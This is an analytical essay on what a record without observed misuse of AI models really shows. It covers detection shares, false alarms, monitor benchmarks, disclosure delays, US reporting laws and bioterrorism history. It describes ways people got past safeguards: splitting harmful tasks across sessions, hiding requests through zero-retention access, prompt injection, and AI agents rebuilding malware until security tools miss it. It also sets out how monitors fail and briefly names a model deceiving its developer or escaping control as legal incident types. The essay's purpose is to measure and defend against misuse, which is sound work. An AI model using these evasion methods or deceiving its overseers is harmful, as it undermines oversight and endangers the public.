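Prior knowledge can also make a record more reassuring than the rule of three suggests. Winkler and colleagues returned to the contrast agent and supposed that doctors expected the new one to be about as risky as the old, with a 95% chance that its risk was below 0.75%. After 167 patients without a reaction, these doctors would be 95% sure that the risk was below 0.11%, compared with 1.8% under the rule. The extra confidence comes mostly from their initial beliefs, so it is only as good as their reasons for holding them. For an AI model,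 those reasons could include careful tests with the safeguards off, or experience with very similar models.

Starting from a neutral position does not avoid the issue. Winkler and colleagues compared several formulas that statisticians use to represent no prior information. With zero observed cases, the formulas gave different results, and some put the upper limit for the contrast agent's risk close to zero. With more data, the differences would usually be small.

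They also warn against using the upper limit in further calculations as a precaution. Smith's newborn daughter was the first baby to test positive in an experimental screening program, after about 13,000 correct negative results. Using the rule of three's upper limit as the false alarm rate gave a 1.8% chance that she had the disorder. Using the average of the plausible rates gave 5.3%, so the cautious choice understated the chance of a serious illness.

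If someone starts with complete ignorance in Littlewood and Strigini's sense, a year with no observed misuse leaves an average estimate of 1 case a year and an upper limit of 3. The average is better for predicting how much misuse to expect, and the limit is better for judging how high the rate could plausibly be.

### Where the assumptions fail for misuse

These calculations assume that the rate stays constant and that cases are independent. Both assumptions are reasonable for reactions to a contrast agent, but misuse often violates them because people who misuse a model learn from experience and from each other.

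Unlike the hazards a driverless car meets on the road, attackers search for weaknesses in safeguards and try again when they fail. The misuse rate can therefore rise sharply even if the model doesn't change. Amazon's researchers discovered a way around Fable 5's classifiers. If criminals had found it first, the lack of incidents before then would not have helped predict how much misuse followed. The rate can also fall, as interest in misusing GPT-2 did on the forums OpenAI monitored.

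When the rate changes, the chance of a clean record depends on the number of cases expected over the whole period. A clean year still limits that number to about 3, but it no longer limits the rate at the end of the year. If misuse doubles every six months because models improve and attackers gain experience, a clean year is compatible with 3 expected cases that year and 12 the next. Butler and Finelli noted that changing rates make the problem harder, because testers have to estimate a separate rate for each point in time.

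Releasing new versions weakens this evidence further. A developer that releases a new model every two months may go a year without an observed case across six models, which limits the average rate to 3 cases a year. But the latest model's record covers only two months, so the limit for that model alone is 18 cases a year. Combining the records is valid only if the models are about equally dangerous, and developers release new models because they can do more. Even a small repair raises the same problem. Littlewood and Strigini observe that repairing software can introduce a new fault, and that the only way to be confident it hasn't is to run the repaired program for a long time.

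A developer might also argue from the fact that its previous models all turned out to be safe. Littlewood and Strigini considered a similar claim about companies with a reliable method of writing software. If an observer starts out ignorant of how often the method works, and it has succeeded n times out of n, the probability that it will succeed again is (n + 1)/(n + 2). After six safe models, the chance that the seventh is unsafe would still be one in eight. They thought even this estimate was probably optimistic, because each new product differs from the earlier ones.

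Cases of misuse also tend to come in groups. If someone publishes a universal jailbreak, hundreds of people may use it in the same week, so their cases are not independent. If a model leads to an average of 20 independent cases a year, the chance of a year with no cases is about 2 in a billion. If the same average comes from outbreaks of 100 cases, with one outbreak every five years on average, the chance is exp(−0.2), or 82%. A year with no cases therefore nearly rules out an average of 20 a year if cases are independent, but is almost no evidence against it if they come in outbreaks like these.

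The remedy is to count outbreaks instead of cases when calculating m1 and m0. One clean year then rules out more than about 3 outbreaks a year, but if each involved 100 people, 300 cases a year could still occur. This seriously weakens clean records as evidence for models that depend on safeguards, because one successful method can defeat a safeguard for everyone at once.

Adding more safeguards helps less than simple multiplication suggests. Two classifiers that each miss 1% of dangerous requests would together miss only 1 in 10,000 if their failures were independent. Littlewood and Strigini describe experiments in which separate teams wrote versions of the same program, hoping they would fail on different inputs. The combined systems were more reliable than single versions, but much less so than if the versions had failed independently, because some inputs were harder than others and several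 versions failed on them together. Similarly, requests that get past one classifier are more likely to get past the next, and attackers will look for those requests.

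## Estimating how much misuse would be detected

The rule of three assumes that someone notices every case of misuse and connects it to the model. That is rarely true, so the calculation has to include the detection share d, the fraction of misuse of a given kind that someone eventually notices and attributes to the model. If d is 20%, four out of five cases go unnoticed or are never attributed to the model.

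An outsider can roughly estimate d by following a harmful request through each point where somebody might notice it, first inside the company that runs the model and then outside it.

### Inside the company

Real-time classifiers are the first check on a harmful request, but they have to be fast and cheap to run, and they often miss requests that look harmless on their own. Anthropic describes a procurement manager in Moscow who used Claude to find goods with both civilian and military uses, probably for Russian defense customers. The company found this hard to detect because each request for a quote or a supplier's name seemed "individually mundane".

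Fraud can be just as hard to see from a conversation alone. An app studio in China used Claude to run fake profiles on more than 20 dating apps. In two weeks of April 2026, at least 25,000 people talked with these profiles, and Claude handled about 2.36 million messages. The studio's instructions to Claude read like those of an ordinary companion app, and no exchange showed how the studio made its money.

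Some users deliberately split up harmful work. A group in northern Yemen used Claude to write guidance software for rockets and missiles, and spread the work over several sessions so that its purpose wasn't clear from any single session. Anthropic's safeguards blocked many, but not all, of the group's requests.

Reviewing logs later can partly solve this problem, because reviewers can compare sessions and accounts and use slower, more accurate tools. In its February 2026 risk report, Anthropic said it had de-emphasized this kind of review, which it calls offline monitoring, for chemical and biological misuse. That may have been a sensible use of staff, since blocking a request prevents harm, while reviewing it a week later may be too late. But it also meant relying less on one of the better ways to find misuse that the classifiers missed, which makes the absence of observed biological misuse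 harder to interpret.

Reviewers also need logs. Under zero data retention, a service arrangement available to some customers, the provider does not keep the content of requests. A classifier may still check a request while the provider is processing it, but nobody can read the request later.

Human investigators can find activity that isn't visible in any single request. In May 2026 a classifier blocked a request for help with a grant application to study the chikungunya virus. The proposed work was gain-of-function research, which gives an organism new or stronger properties. Anthropic investigated further, partly because the research was to take place at a military institute, and found a platform that gave dozens of life scientists covert access to Claude and used a zero-retention service to hide what they asked. Anthropic banned the accounts it found, but the operator returned within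 days, and the platform's users continued to reach Claude through partners with zero data retention. So even when Anthropic knew about a group, it could probably see only part of what the group was doing.

Investigators also have to judge research whose purpose is ambiguous. Two of Anthropic's five biological cases involved venoms and toxins that could lead to new medicines or to weapons. The company's classifier let most of this work through because it was designed to keep novices from making known weapons, not to judge experts' research on new compounds. Anthropic does not claim that any of the scientists intended harm, and scientists may not know what their work is for. Most of the thousands of researchers in Biopreparat, the Soviet biological weapons program, believed they were doing basic or defensive research. Anyone estimating d for biological misuse must first decide whether such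 projects count as misuse. The detection share could be high for people who openly ask for a weapon and close to zero for a state laboratory with a plausible medical project.

Detection is also harder to estimate when customers reach Claude through Amazon's or Google's cloud instead of Anthropic's own service, as many do. The cloud company usually knows who pays the bill, which can help an investigation, but each company may hold only part of the evidence.

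### Outside the company

If the provider misses a case, other people may still notice the harm, but they also have to connect it to a model, which victims can seldom do. In *A Pragmatic Classification Framework for AI Incident Monitoring*, Mengesha, Owen and colleagues (2026) report that about 4,400 of the roughly 73,000 investment fraud complaints the FBI received in 2025 mentioned AI. They think the criminals used AI more often than the complaints show, but victims can report only what they noticed.

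Security firms examine victims' computers, so they see the attacker's malware and servers but rarely the attacker's conversations with a model. In July 2026 Microsoft described how spies were attacking travelers through hotel Wi-Fi. In September Anthropic reported, based on its own investigation, that the group behind these attacks had used Claude at every stage of its operations. David Agranovich, who founded Meta's threat-disruption team and now works at Google, wrote in a post quoted by Martin that the public knows about the cases in Anthropic's threat report only because Anthropic investigated them. He warned that companies will stop sharing such findings unless someone rewards or requires it.

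Police can seize a suspect's devices and ask a provider for records, and a trial can make this evidence public. But police need a suspect first, and governments sometimes keep terrorism cases secret. Failed attacks are even less likely to become known, since there may be no victim to report them.

Public incident databases are the last stage of detection and catch the least misuse. When Mengesha and colleagues wrote, the AI Incident Database, which relies on volunteers' submissions, held 1,460 incidents. The OECD's monitor, which uses software to collect incidents from the news, held 9,218. A case must pass six steps to reach either database. Someone must detect the harm, recognize that AI played a part, record it and report it. The database must then pick up the report, and the case must fit its definitions. If half of the remaining cases passed each step, fewer than 2% of all cases would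 reach the database.

Mengesha and colleagues searched the AI Incident Database for AI-enabled attacks that had caused data breaches at large financial firms. They found one matching entry for the year to October 2024 and two for the following year. A 2026 Verizon report drew on 793 people or groups that Anthropic alone had caught breaking its rules between March 2025 and February 2026. The figures are not directly comparable, because the 793 were not all attacking banks and many may never have breached anything. But the difference suggests that a provider can detect much more misuse than a database built from news stories records.

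The databases' gaps are also uneven. *Whose Risks Count?* (2026) notes that because the databases rely on media coverage, they over-represent incidents involving large, English-speaking companies. They are also better at recording dramatic events than slow or hidden ones. *The Agent Incident Registry* (2026), which catalogs public reports of incidents involving AI agents, warns that its counts depend on who publishes reports, so they can't be used to estimate how common incidents are. It also gives a malware campaign one record, however many victims it had. Developers have much fuller data about their own systems, but outsiders cannot analyze it, according to *Incident Analysis for AI Agents* (2025).

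Companies' own misuse totals have a different bias. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* (2026), a proposal for insuring AI agents, notes that companies investing more in detection find more violations. A developer that reports very few cases may therefore have a safe model or a small investigations team.

A rough calculation with invented figures shows how these losses combine. Suppose a provider's software flags 60% of cases of some kind of misuse, staff review 60% of the flagged cases, and they recognize half of the cases they review. The provider then finds 18% of all cases. Outside the provider, suppose victims notice 40% of cases, investigators connect a tenth of those to the model, and half of these become public. This second route finds 2% of all cases. If the two routes are independent, together they find about 20%.

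Anyone can download an open-weight model and run it without a provider watching, so only the outside route remains and d falls to 2%. If a model runs only on the provider's own service, an outsider's d will still be lower than 20% unless the company publishes everything it finds.

### Why false alarms limit detection

In practice, staff might review far less than the assumed 60% of what their software flags, because harmful conversations are rare and even a very good detector produces mostly false alarms.

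Suppose one conversation in a million is harmful, and a detector catches 99% of harmful conversations and wrongly flags 0.1% of harmless ones. In a million conversations, it will almost certainly catch the harmful one but also flag about 1,000 harmless ones. A reviewer who opens a flagged conversation has about one chance in 1,000 of finding misuse.

If the service handles 100 million conversations a day, the detector raises about 100,000 false alarms daily. Checking them at five minutes each would take more than 1,000 full-time reviewers. If the company can review only a tenth of the alarms, it will find about 10% of the harmful conversations, even though its detector flags 99% of them.

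A much larger share of the same detector's alarms are correct when misuse is more common. If one conversation in 1,000 is harmful, it raises only about one false alarm for each true one. *Evaluating Deception, Not Just Deepfakes* (2026) gives a similar example in which a defense stops 90% of attacks and wrongly interferes with 1% of harmless interactions. Nearly half of its interventions are correct when attacks make up 1% of interactions, but fewer than 1% are correct when attacks make up 0.01%.

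*What Standard Evaluations Hide About Detectors of Hijacked LLM Agents* (2026) measured this problem in software that looks for AI agents under an attacker's control. One detector scored well on a standard measure that ignores how rare attacks are. When it was set to catch 80% of attacks and 2% of the agents' runs contained one, it raised 12.2 false alarms for every true one. If 0.1% of runs contained an attack, only 0.4% of its alarms would be correct. It also flagged 39% of harmless runs chosen to be difficult, compared with 12% of ordinary harmless runs. Misuse monitors probably have similar trouble with virologists and security researchers, whose legitimate work looks most like misuse.

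A company can reduce false alarms by setting its detector to flag fewer conversations, but the detector then misses more misuse. It can also pass flagged conversations to a second, slower detector, which helps as long as the two make different mistakes. Or it can search only where misuse is likely, for example among accounts that hide their location. This greatly reduces false alarms, but it misses anyone misusing the model outside that group.

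### Two public tests of monitors

Developers rarely let outsiders test their in-house monitors, so the public evidence comes mainly from other systems. *The Bitter Lesson of Misuse Detection* (Mariaccia, Segerie and Dorn, 2025) tested commercial and open-source misuse detectors, along with general language models that were asked whether a prompt was harmful. It used 990 harmless, borderline and harmful prompts covering 11 categories of harm, and more than 5,000 disguised versions of them.

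The general models did better than the specialized products. GPT-4 caught about 87% of harmful prompts, disguised or not, and wrongly flagged 1.5% of harmless ones. NeMo, a system from the chipmaker Nvidia, came closest among the specialized products, catching 80% to 86% of harmful prompts, but it wrongly flagged 19% of harmless ones. Another product, LLM Guard, raised no false alarms but missed nearly all harmful questions that were asked directly. It seemed to detect the style of familiar jailbreaks rather than harmful content.

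These models are now old, and Mariaccia and colleagues could not test the monitors that companies such as Anthropic use themselves, which may be much better. The study also looked only at single prompts, so its results don't cover harmful work that someone spreads over a long conversation.

Pramod, Oldfield and Bibi studied that problem in *Towards a Unified Misuse Monitoring Benchmark* (October 2026). They assembled about 6,200 transcripts of AI agents. In 582 of the basic transcripts, a user splits a harmful task into smaller requests, typically seven, that each look innocent on their own. The dataset also includes similar harmless conversations for comparison. Other transcripts contain prompt injections, in which an outsider hides instructions in material that the agent reads.

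Pramod and colleagues tested 17 monitor configurations, allowing each to flag up to 10% of harmless conversations. Most caught between 78% and 96% of the divided tasks, but only 14% to 50% of the first flags came between the agent's first harmful step and the completion of the task. Nearly all the others came too early, often during harmless preparations. Early flags make it hard to block the right action, but they are less of a problem when recording misuse, since a reviewer could still read on and find the harm.

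A 10% false-alarm rate would be unworkable for a company reviewing all its traffic. If one conversation in a million were harmful, it would produce at least 100,000 false alarms for each true one. The rate on ordinary traffic might be lower, because the harmless conversations in the study were chosen to resemble the harmful ones. But the study also made detection easier than it often is in practice, because each harmful task was complete within one conversation, unlike the Yemen group's task.

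The study also shows why a detection rate for one kind of misuse may not apply to another. A monitor that judged the intent of requests was very good at telling harmful tasks from harmless ones when users had split the tasks into parts, but it did little better than guessing on prompt injections. Pramod and colleagues add that a monitor could do well on their test and still fail against someone deliberately trying to avoid it. The detection rates in both studies are therefore best read as optimistic estimates for the first stage of detection, before anyone has reviewed a flag or identified a culprit.

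### Three ways to measure the detection share

The most direct method is to have trusted testers imitate misuse without warning the monitoring staff, then count how many attempts the staff find and correctly identify. If they identify 10 out of 50, the estimated detection rate d is 20%, with a 95% confidence interval of about 10% to 34%. This method works even when nobody has found any real misuse, so it is especially useful for checking a clean record.

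Anthropic already tests one stage in a similar way. It regularly sends the same prompts to Claude on Amazon's cloud, Google's cloud and its own service to check that the classifiers block the same content on each. This shows whether the classifiers are running, but not whether investigators would find someone who got past them. The test also has to cover every access route. The biological classifiers were off for nearly a year, which a few test prompts sent through the human feedback contractors' accounts might have revealed within a day.

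In planted tests, testers can imitate only the misuse they think of, and skilled attackers are harder to detect. The tests are therefore likely to overestimate the detection rate for the attackers who matter most.

A second method is to search a random sample of old conversations more thoroughly and see how many of the cases found were already known. If the new search finds 25 cases and the company had caught 5 of them at the time, d is about 20%. The new search will miss some cases too, so the true figure is probably lower.

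In 2026 Anthropic searched 30 days of activity linked to adversarial state institutions and found roughly 35 distinct research efforts. Most were ordinary civilian science, but some could have had harmful uses. To estimate from this search what share of misuse Anthropic detects, one would also need to know how many of the efforts counted as misuse and how many of those Anthropic had already found. Even then, the estimate would apply only to the institutions it searched for, not to an amateur working alone. Such a search also can't recover conversations that the provider never kept.

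The third method compares two independent sources. Biologists use it to count animals by catching and marking some, releasing them, and checking how many of the next catch have marks. Suppose a provider finds 40 cases of misuse in a year and a security firm separately finds 30, with 6 cases on both lists. The provider found 6 of the firm's 30 cases, or 20%. If those 30 are typical, the provider finds 20% of all cases, so its 40 cases imply a total of 40 × 30 / 6 = 200. Together, the provider and the firm found 40 + 30 − 6 = 64 cases, or 32% of the estimated total.

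With only 6 cases in common, the estimate is rough. A standard correction for small numbers lowers the total to about 181, with a 95% range of about 80 to 281, so the detection share could be anywhere from 23% to 80%.

The larger problem is that sources are seldom independent. Anthropic shares its findings with other companies and governments, and security firms publish reports that providers then use in their own investigations. This sharing makes the overlap larger than it would be if the sources were independent, so the estimated total is too low and the detection share too high. If the provider had passed 14 more of its cases to the security firm, and these had replaced 14 that only the firm had found, the lists would share 20 cases instead of 6. The estimated total would fall from 200 to 60, and the detection share would appear to be 83%.

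The estimate is also too low when some cases are easy for everyone to find and others are hard, because both sources then find the careless criminals and miss most of the careful ones. It is too high when the sources look in different places. If one covers mostly fraud and the other mostly espionage, they will have few cases in common even if each finds nearly everything in its own field.

Theodoro (2026), in *Estimating the agent actions that no log recorded*, tested the method on a related problem, counting the actions of AI agents when every log is incomplete. In a live test with real losses, the 95% range contained the true number in 269 of 277 usable runs. But the method failed in simulations where the logs were more likely to lose the actions that the third source of evidence could not detect. When those losses were only a fifth more common, the range contained the true number 19% of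 the time, and nothing in the result indicated a problem. Theodoro therefore concludes that users must check the method's conditions by studying how the logs work.

Investigators must also recognize when two sources describe the same case, which is difficult if both withhold names. Missed matches make the estimated total too high, and false matches make it too low.

Comparing sources also requires known cases. If both sources found nothing, the formula becomes zero divided by zero. An analyst could use the value of d from a more common kind of misuse, such as fraud, but it would be reliable only if people notice both kinds about equally often. For a harm with no known cases, planted tests are usually the better choice.

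### Correcting the rule of three

If misuse occurs r times a year and people notice only a fraction d of cases, the expected number of detections in T years falls from rT to drT, and the upper limit on r rises from 3/T to about 3/(dT). If d is 0.2, the limit after one year with no detected cases rises from 3 cases a year to 15.

| Detection share | Upper limit after one clean year |
|---|---|
| 100% | 3 cases |
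| 50% | 6 cases |
| 20% | 15 cases |
| 5% | 60 cases |
| 2% | 150 cases |

For Claude Fable 5's nine public weeks up to the end of August 2026, the upper limit on cyberattacks was 17 a year if Anthropic noticed every one. If it noticed only 20% of them, the limit would be about 87 a year.

A low detection share also makes it harder to tell a dangerous model from a safe one. In the earlier example, with 3 expected detections for the dangerous model and 0.3 for the safe one, the likelihood ratio was about 15. If people notice only 20% of cases, the expected detections fall to 0.6 and 0.06, and the ratio falls to 1.7. Someone who began with a 50% probability that the model was dangerous would lower it to 37% after seeing no misuse, instead of 6%.

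Uncertainty about d makes a clean record weaker evidence of safety. With 15 cases a year and a detection share of exactly 20%, the chance of a clean year is 5%. If the share is instead equally likely to be 2% or 38%, which also averages 20%, the chance rises to 37%, almost entirely because the share may be only 2%. An analyst who needs a cautious limit should therefore use the lowest plausible value of d, not the average. In the example with 50 planted tests, that value was about 10%, so one clean year would not rule out a rate of up to 30 cases a year.

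## Allowing for late detection and disclosure

The detection share counts every case that someone eventually notices, but some of those cases are still unknown when a person judges the record. A clean record therefore needs a further correction for the disclosure delay, the time from the start of misuse to the day that person can learn of it.

### The stages of a delay

A typical case of misuse goes through preparation, the harmful act, detection, attribution to a model, and disclosure. Preparation can take months. Anthropic's September 2026 threat report describes a group of Russian freelancers who created their Claude accounts between late 2025 and early 2026 but began building software for an attack-drone swarm only in mid-May. A Chinese-speaking hacking group used Claude to find unknown flaws in network equipment and kept the working exploits in a private collection. Attacks using those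 exploits could come long after the misuse that produced them.

The harmful act itself may take only hours. One criminal went from a single stolen developer token to full control of a victim's cloud environment in about three hours.

A provider sometimes detects an operation before it causes harm, while people are still building it. Anthropic banned one account that was developing a commercial surveillance platform when the platform was still in its pilot stage. In other cases the harm becomes public before anyone attributes it to a model. For about two months after Microsoft publicly described the hotel Wi-Fi attacks, the public had no reason to count them against Claude.

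Companies can investigate misuse quickly but take much longer to publish what they found, because they save cases for periodic reports. *Disrupting the first reported AI orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* says that Anthropic mapped the 2025 campaign within ten days of detecting it. Anthropic published threat reports in March, August and November 2025, but the next came out on September 10, 2026. It covers operations that the company had disrupted since December, so some cases may have waited about nine months. On September 9, someone who relied only on these reports would have seen no new cases for about ten months.

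In one case in the report, a French advertising agency ran some 70 fake news sites with articles that Claude wrote or rewrote. Anthropic dates signs of coordination to September 11, 2025, when the sites published almost identical articles about Congo and Rwanda within three minutes of each other. Anthropic published its account of the network 364 days later.

The delay also depends on who is judging the record. Anthropic's investigators can count a case as soon as they find it, but a regulator has to wait until the company reports it, and the public has to wait until someone publishes it.

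### Why the latest months look cleanest

Recent misuse has had less time to surface than older misuse, so the last few months of any record look cleaner than they were. Epidemiologists have the same problem during an outbreak. People who fall ill this week may not see a doctor, get a test result and appear in the official statistics until next week or later. Recent cases can therefore seem to fall even while the outbreak is growing.

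Epidemiologists correct for reporting delays by nowcasting, which uses past delays to estimate how many cases have yet to be reported. Suppose 40% of cases usually reach the statistics within a week. If 80 cases from the latest week have arrived so far, the best estimate for that week's total is 80/0.4, or 200.

When no misuse has been observed, the analyst has to correct for late detection by reducing the exposure. If only 40% of the misuse from a given week would have surfaced by now, that week counts as 0.4 of a week. Dividing the count of incidents by 0.4 would not help, because the result would still be zero.

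Estimates of the delay are likely to be too low, because they come from cases that have already surfaced. If a model came out nine months ago, every known case of its misuse must have surfaced within nine months. Early estimates of the time from HIV infection to AIDS had this problem, since the first patients to fall ill were those whose disease had developed fastest.

### How long the delays are

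The best data cover only one part of the delay, the time intruders spend in a computer network before anyone detects them. *M-Trends 2026* (Kutscher, 2026) reports a median of 14 days, up from 11 the year before, based on more than 500,000 hours of investigations in 2025 by Mandiant, Google's incident response business. The median for espionage was 122 days, and some intruders who used BRICKSTORM, a backdoor that hides in network equipment, went undetected for nearly 400 days. Mandiant (2026) attributes the rise in the overall median to intruders staying hidden longer, often in equipment that security software does not monitor.

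The difference between crime and espionage is unsurprising, since extortionists have to contact their victims to get paid, while spies have good reason to stay quiet. An analyst should therefore estimate the delay separately for each kind of misuse, as with the detection share.

Evidence can also be lost during long delays. Kutscher notes that companies commonly keep logs for only 90 days, so if an intruder stays for a year, investigators may be unable to tell how the attack began. They are then less likely to connect the attack to a model, which lowers the detection share as well.

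Mandiant's figures probably understate the full delay. They leave out intrusions that nobody has discovered yet, and they cover only the time up to detection, not the time it takes to attribute the attack to a model or publish the case. They also mostly cover attacks in which AI played little part, and AI could make detection slower. The Russian-linked group GTG-20006, which carried out the hotel attacks, had AI agents test its malware against security products and rebuild it until the products no longer recognized it.

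Anthropic reports how long some of the misuse lasted. An attacker linked to the extortion group ShinyHunters used a victim's stolen API key for roughly three weeks to attack other organizations. A French-speaking hacktivist ran a campaign for a month entirely on stolen keys, mixing the traffic with that of the keys' legitimate owners. These durations measure how long the attackers kept their access, not how long the public waited to hear about it.

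Anthropic's written account of GTG-20006 gives neither a start date nor a total duration. It gives only the period of the cyber operations in the report, December 2025 to August 2026. An outsider therefore can't calculate the delay between first known misuse and detection for one of the most serious cases. Anthropic could solve this by publishing both dates with each case.

### Correcting the length of the record

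The simplest correction assumes that a case has the same chance of surfacing each day until it does, so delays follow an exponential distribution. If the average delay is m years, the chance that a case has surfaced within t years of starting is 1 − exp(−t/m).

With an average delay of six months, a case that began a year ago has an 86% chance of having surfaced. The chance is 63% for a case that began six months ago, 39% for one that began three months ago, and 15% for one that began one month ago.

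Adding up these chances over a record of T years gives the record's effective length, T − m(1 − exp(−T/m)), where m is the average delay in years. For a one-year record and an average delay of six months, this is 1 − 0.5 × (1 − exp(−2)), or about 0.57 of a year. The upper limit on the misuse rate is then 3/(0.57d), where d is the detection share. If d is 20%, allowing for the delay raises the limit from 15 cases a year to about 26.

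| Average delay | Effective length of one clean year | Upper limit if people eventually notice 20% of cases |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1.00 year | 15 cases a year |
| 1 month | 0.92 | 16 |
| 3 months | 0.75 | 20 |
| 6 months | 0.57 | 26 |
| 1 year | 0.37 | 41 |
| 2 years | 0.21 | 70 |

An average delay of six months is a reasonable assumption for espionage. An exponential delay with that average has a median of about 126 days, close to Mandiant's 122 days, although Mandiant's figure excludes the time needed for attribution and disclosure. Six months is probably too long for extortion.

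The delay also makes it harder to tell a dangerous model from a safe one. In the earlier example, a detection share of 20% reduced the likelihood ratio from 15 to 1.7. A six-month average delay reduces it further, to 1.4. Someone who began with a 50% probability that the model was dangerous would lower it only to 42% after a year with no observed misuse.

Delays in detection and disclosure weaken the evidence from short records most. Claude Fable 5 had nine public weeks up to the end of August 2026. If they are treated as one continuous period and judged on the last day, their effective length would be about ten days. With a detection share of 20%, the upper limit on cyberattacks would rise from about 87 a year to about 560. Anthropic's investigators can probably find cases sooner than outsiders. If their average delay is one month, the nine weeks count as about five, and the limit is about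 150 a year.

The record becomes more informative if the analyst waits. If no misuse from a year of deployment has surfaced six months after the year ended, that year counts as 0.84 of a year instead of 0.57, and the upper limit falls from 26 cases a year to 18. After another six months it falls to about 16.

The correction depends on how the delays are distributed, as well as on their average. If every case took exactly six months to surface, a clean year would count as half a year and a clean nine weeks would count as nothing. Periodic reports can have a similar effect, because waiting doesn't help until the next one comes out. A correction that assumes a constant rate of misuse is too small if misuse is increasing, because more of the cases are recent. If misuse doubles every six months, only 47% of the year's detectable cases would have surfaced by the end of the year, compared with 57%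 if the rate is constant.

An analyst must also avoid counting the delay twice. If a developer plants test cases and counts only those its staff find within a month, the detection share already accounts for part of the delay.

### Models change before the evidence arrives

Developers often replace a model before most of the evidence about it is available. Anthropic released Fable 5 in June 2026 and Fable 5.2 five months later. If we ignore Fable 5's suspension in June and assume an average delay of six months, only about a third of the detectable misuse from those five months would have surfaced by the time Fable 5.2 came out. With a new model every two months, the figure would be about 15%.

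Users may also move between models during a single project. In May 2026 Anthropic discovered a researcher who had spent weeks using Claude to plan work on adapting bird flu to mammals. The researcher began with Claude Sonnet 4 and switched to Haiku 4.5 when Anthropic deprecated the older model. Anthropic published the case in September, too late to affect any decision to release Sonnet 4, but the case could still help Anthropic and others judge the safeguards on later models.

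A developer deciding whether to trust its newest model must therefore rely either on that model's very incomplete misuse record or on an older model's record, which is more complete but may not apply to the new one.

### What reporting laws change

Two US states have passed laws that set deadlines for reporting serious AI incidents. California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) gives developers of frontier models 15 days after "discovering" a critical safety incident to report it to the state's Office of Emergency Services. New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act takes effect on January 1, 2027, according to IRMI, a publisher for the insurance industry. BillSponsor's *New York Senate Bill 8828* (2026) shows that the governor signed the act's amended text in March 2026. Both laws require developers to alert an appropriate authority within 24 hours if an incident poses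 an imminent risk of death or serious injury.

*An Act to amend the general business law* (New York State Senate, 2026) ordinarily gives a developer 72 hours to report an incident, starting when it determines that one has occurred or learns enough to reasonably believe that one has. A developer therefore can't gain time by delaying a formal conclusion. California's law does not define "discovering", so there is more room to dispute when its 15 days begin.

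Neither state counts its reporting deadline from the date of the misuse, so a developer has nothing to report until it notices an incident, however long ago the misuse began. Both laws require large developers to publish and follow a framework that covers how they identify incidents, but neither sets a minimum standard for how hard they must look. Members of the public can also report incidents, which may help when a victim notices harm before the developer does.

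Most of the misuse in Anthropic's September report would probably fall outside both laws, because they define a critical safety incident narrowly. One kind is harm from a "catastrophic risk", meaning a single incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or does over $1 billion in damage. The model must also have given expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, carried out a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or escaped its developer's or user's control. The other kinds are death or injury resulting from theft of a model's weights, tampering with them, or loss of control of a model, and certain cases in which a model deceives its developer.

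These conditions exclude a failed attempt to make a biological weapon, because no harm resulted. They could also exclude a very damaging hacking campaign. In the operations that Anthropic describes, people still chose the targets and reviewed the results, so a developer could argue that the attacks had meaningful human oversight.

Even when a developer files a report, the public may not see it. California exempts these reports from its public records law, as the text on the legal site Counsel Stack shows, and New York has a similar exemption. Instead, each state will publish an annual report that combines and anonymizes the information. California's first is due on January 1, 2027, according to the State of California's *Report Section 22757.13 of the Business and Professions Code*, and New York's is due a year later. If California officials review an incident in early January, the public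 might wait almost a year to learn that it happened, and still not know which model was involved.

Officials will benefit more than the public. Suppose the average delay is six months, with four months before the developer discovers an incident and two months after. If the law cuts the two months to 15 days and delays remain exponential, a year without reports counts as about 0.65 of a year for the officials who receive the reports. With a detection share of 20%, the upper limit falls from 26 cases a year to 23. The improvement is small because most of the delay occurs before the 15-day period begins.

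The laws help more with the possibility that a company knows about serious misuse and says nothing. IRMI notes that New York can fine a large developer up to $1 million the first time it fails to report an incident, and up to $3 million after that. California law also prohibits developers from making materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, unless the statements were made in good faith and were reasonable at the time. A developer could therefore be penalized for knowingly concealing a catastrophe, but not for reasonably and honestly saying it had seen no catastrophic misuse, even if its monitoring had missed a case.

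## Rare attempts at catastrophic misuse

A clean record is weakest as evidence about catastrophic misuse, because few people attempt it, most of them fail, and preparation can take months or years. Biological attacks are a good example, because researchers have decades of records on who tried them and what happened.

### Biological attacks since the 1970s

In 1984, members of the Rajneeshee religious movement in Oregon poisoned food with salmonella to make people ill for a short time, not to kill them. *High-risk human-caused pathogen exposure events from 1975-2016* reports 751 infections, 45 hospitalizations, and no deaths.

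The Japanese cult Aum Shinrikyo had deadlier aims and far more money. Righetti (2025), in *Dual-Use AI Capabilities and the Risk of Bioterrorism*, cites an estimate that it spent about $60 million on weapons of mass destruction. According to the article *Aum Shinrikyo*, the cult tried to release botulinum toxin near government buildings in Tokyo in 1990 and 1993. Its leader also took 16 doctors and nurses to Zaire to learn about the Ebola virus and, if possible, bring back samples. All of the cult's known biological attacks failed, but it killed people with the nerve gas sarin, including 14 on the Tokyo subway in 1995.

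The anthrax letters of 2001 killed five people in the United States. The suspected attacker was an anthrax researcher, so he already had the skills and access that Aum Shinrikyo lacked.

The most detailed count comes from START, a terrorism research center at the University of Maryland. *Foundational Datasets* (Binder, 2025) describes START's database of 593 events between 1990 and 2024 in which non-state groups or individuals, mostly with ideological motives, pursued or used chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. Of these events, 284 were attacks or attempted attacks, and only 28 of those involved a biological agent, fewer than one a year worldwide. Since 2011, every biological attack in the database has used a toxin, a poison that cannot spread from person to person.

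Other counts differ because they are based on different definitions of an incident. *From pandemics to preparedness* cites 33 terrorist attacks with biological agents from 1970 to 2019. *Existential Risk and Cost-Effective Biosecurity* cites 42 bioterrorism incidents from 1972 to 2014, but notes that many recorded incidents are hoaxes, threats or attacks that hurt nobody. The estimates it gives range from 0.35 to 3.5 incidents a year.

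As far as anyone knows, no non-state group has carried out a catastrophic biological attack in the past 50 years. By the rule of three, this rules out only rates above 0.06 a year, or about one attack every 17 years. Fifty years without an attack is therefore consistent with a risk that most governments would consider intolerable.

### Attempts that came to light late

Some attempts were missing from the record for years. In the summer of 1993, Aum Shinrikyo sprayed anthrax bacteria from the roof of its building in Tokyo. Police and journalists reported foul smells and the deaths of some pets but did not know the cause. Laboratory tests between 1999 and 2001 identified the bacteria in a stored sample (Takahashi, Keim and colleagues, 2004, *Bacillus anthracis Bioterrorism Incident, Kameido, Tokyo, 1993*). The strain was one that Japan used to vaccinate animals, which helps explain why a 1999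 survey found no human cases. *Anthrax revisited* states that Japanese police and intelligence uncovered only a small part of the cult's program, so the record is still incomplete.

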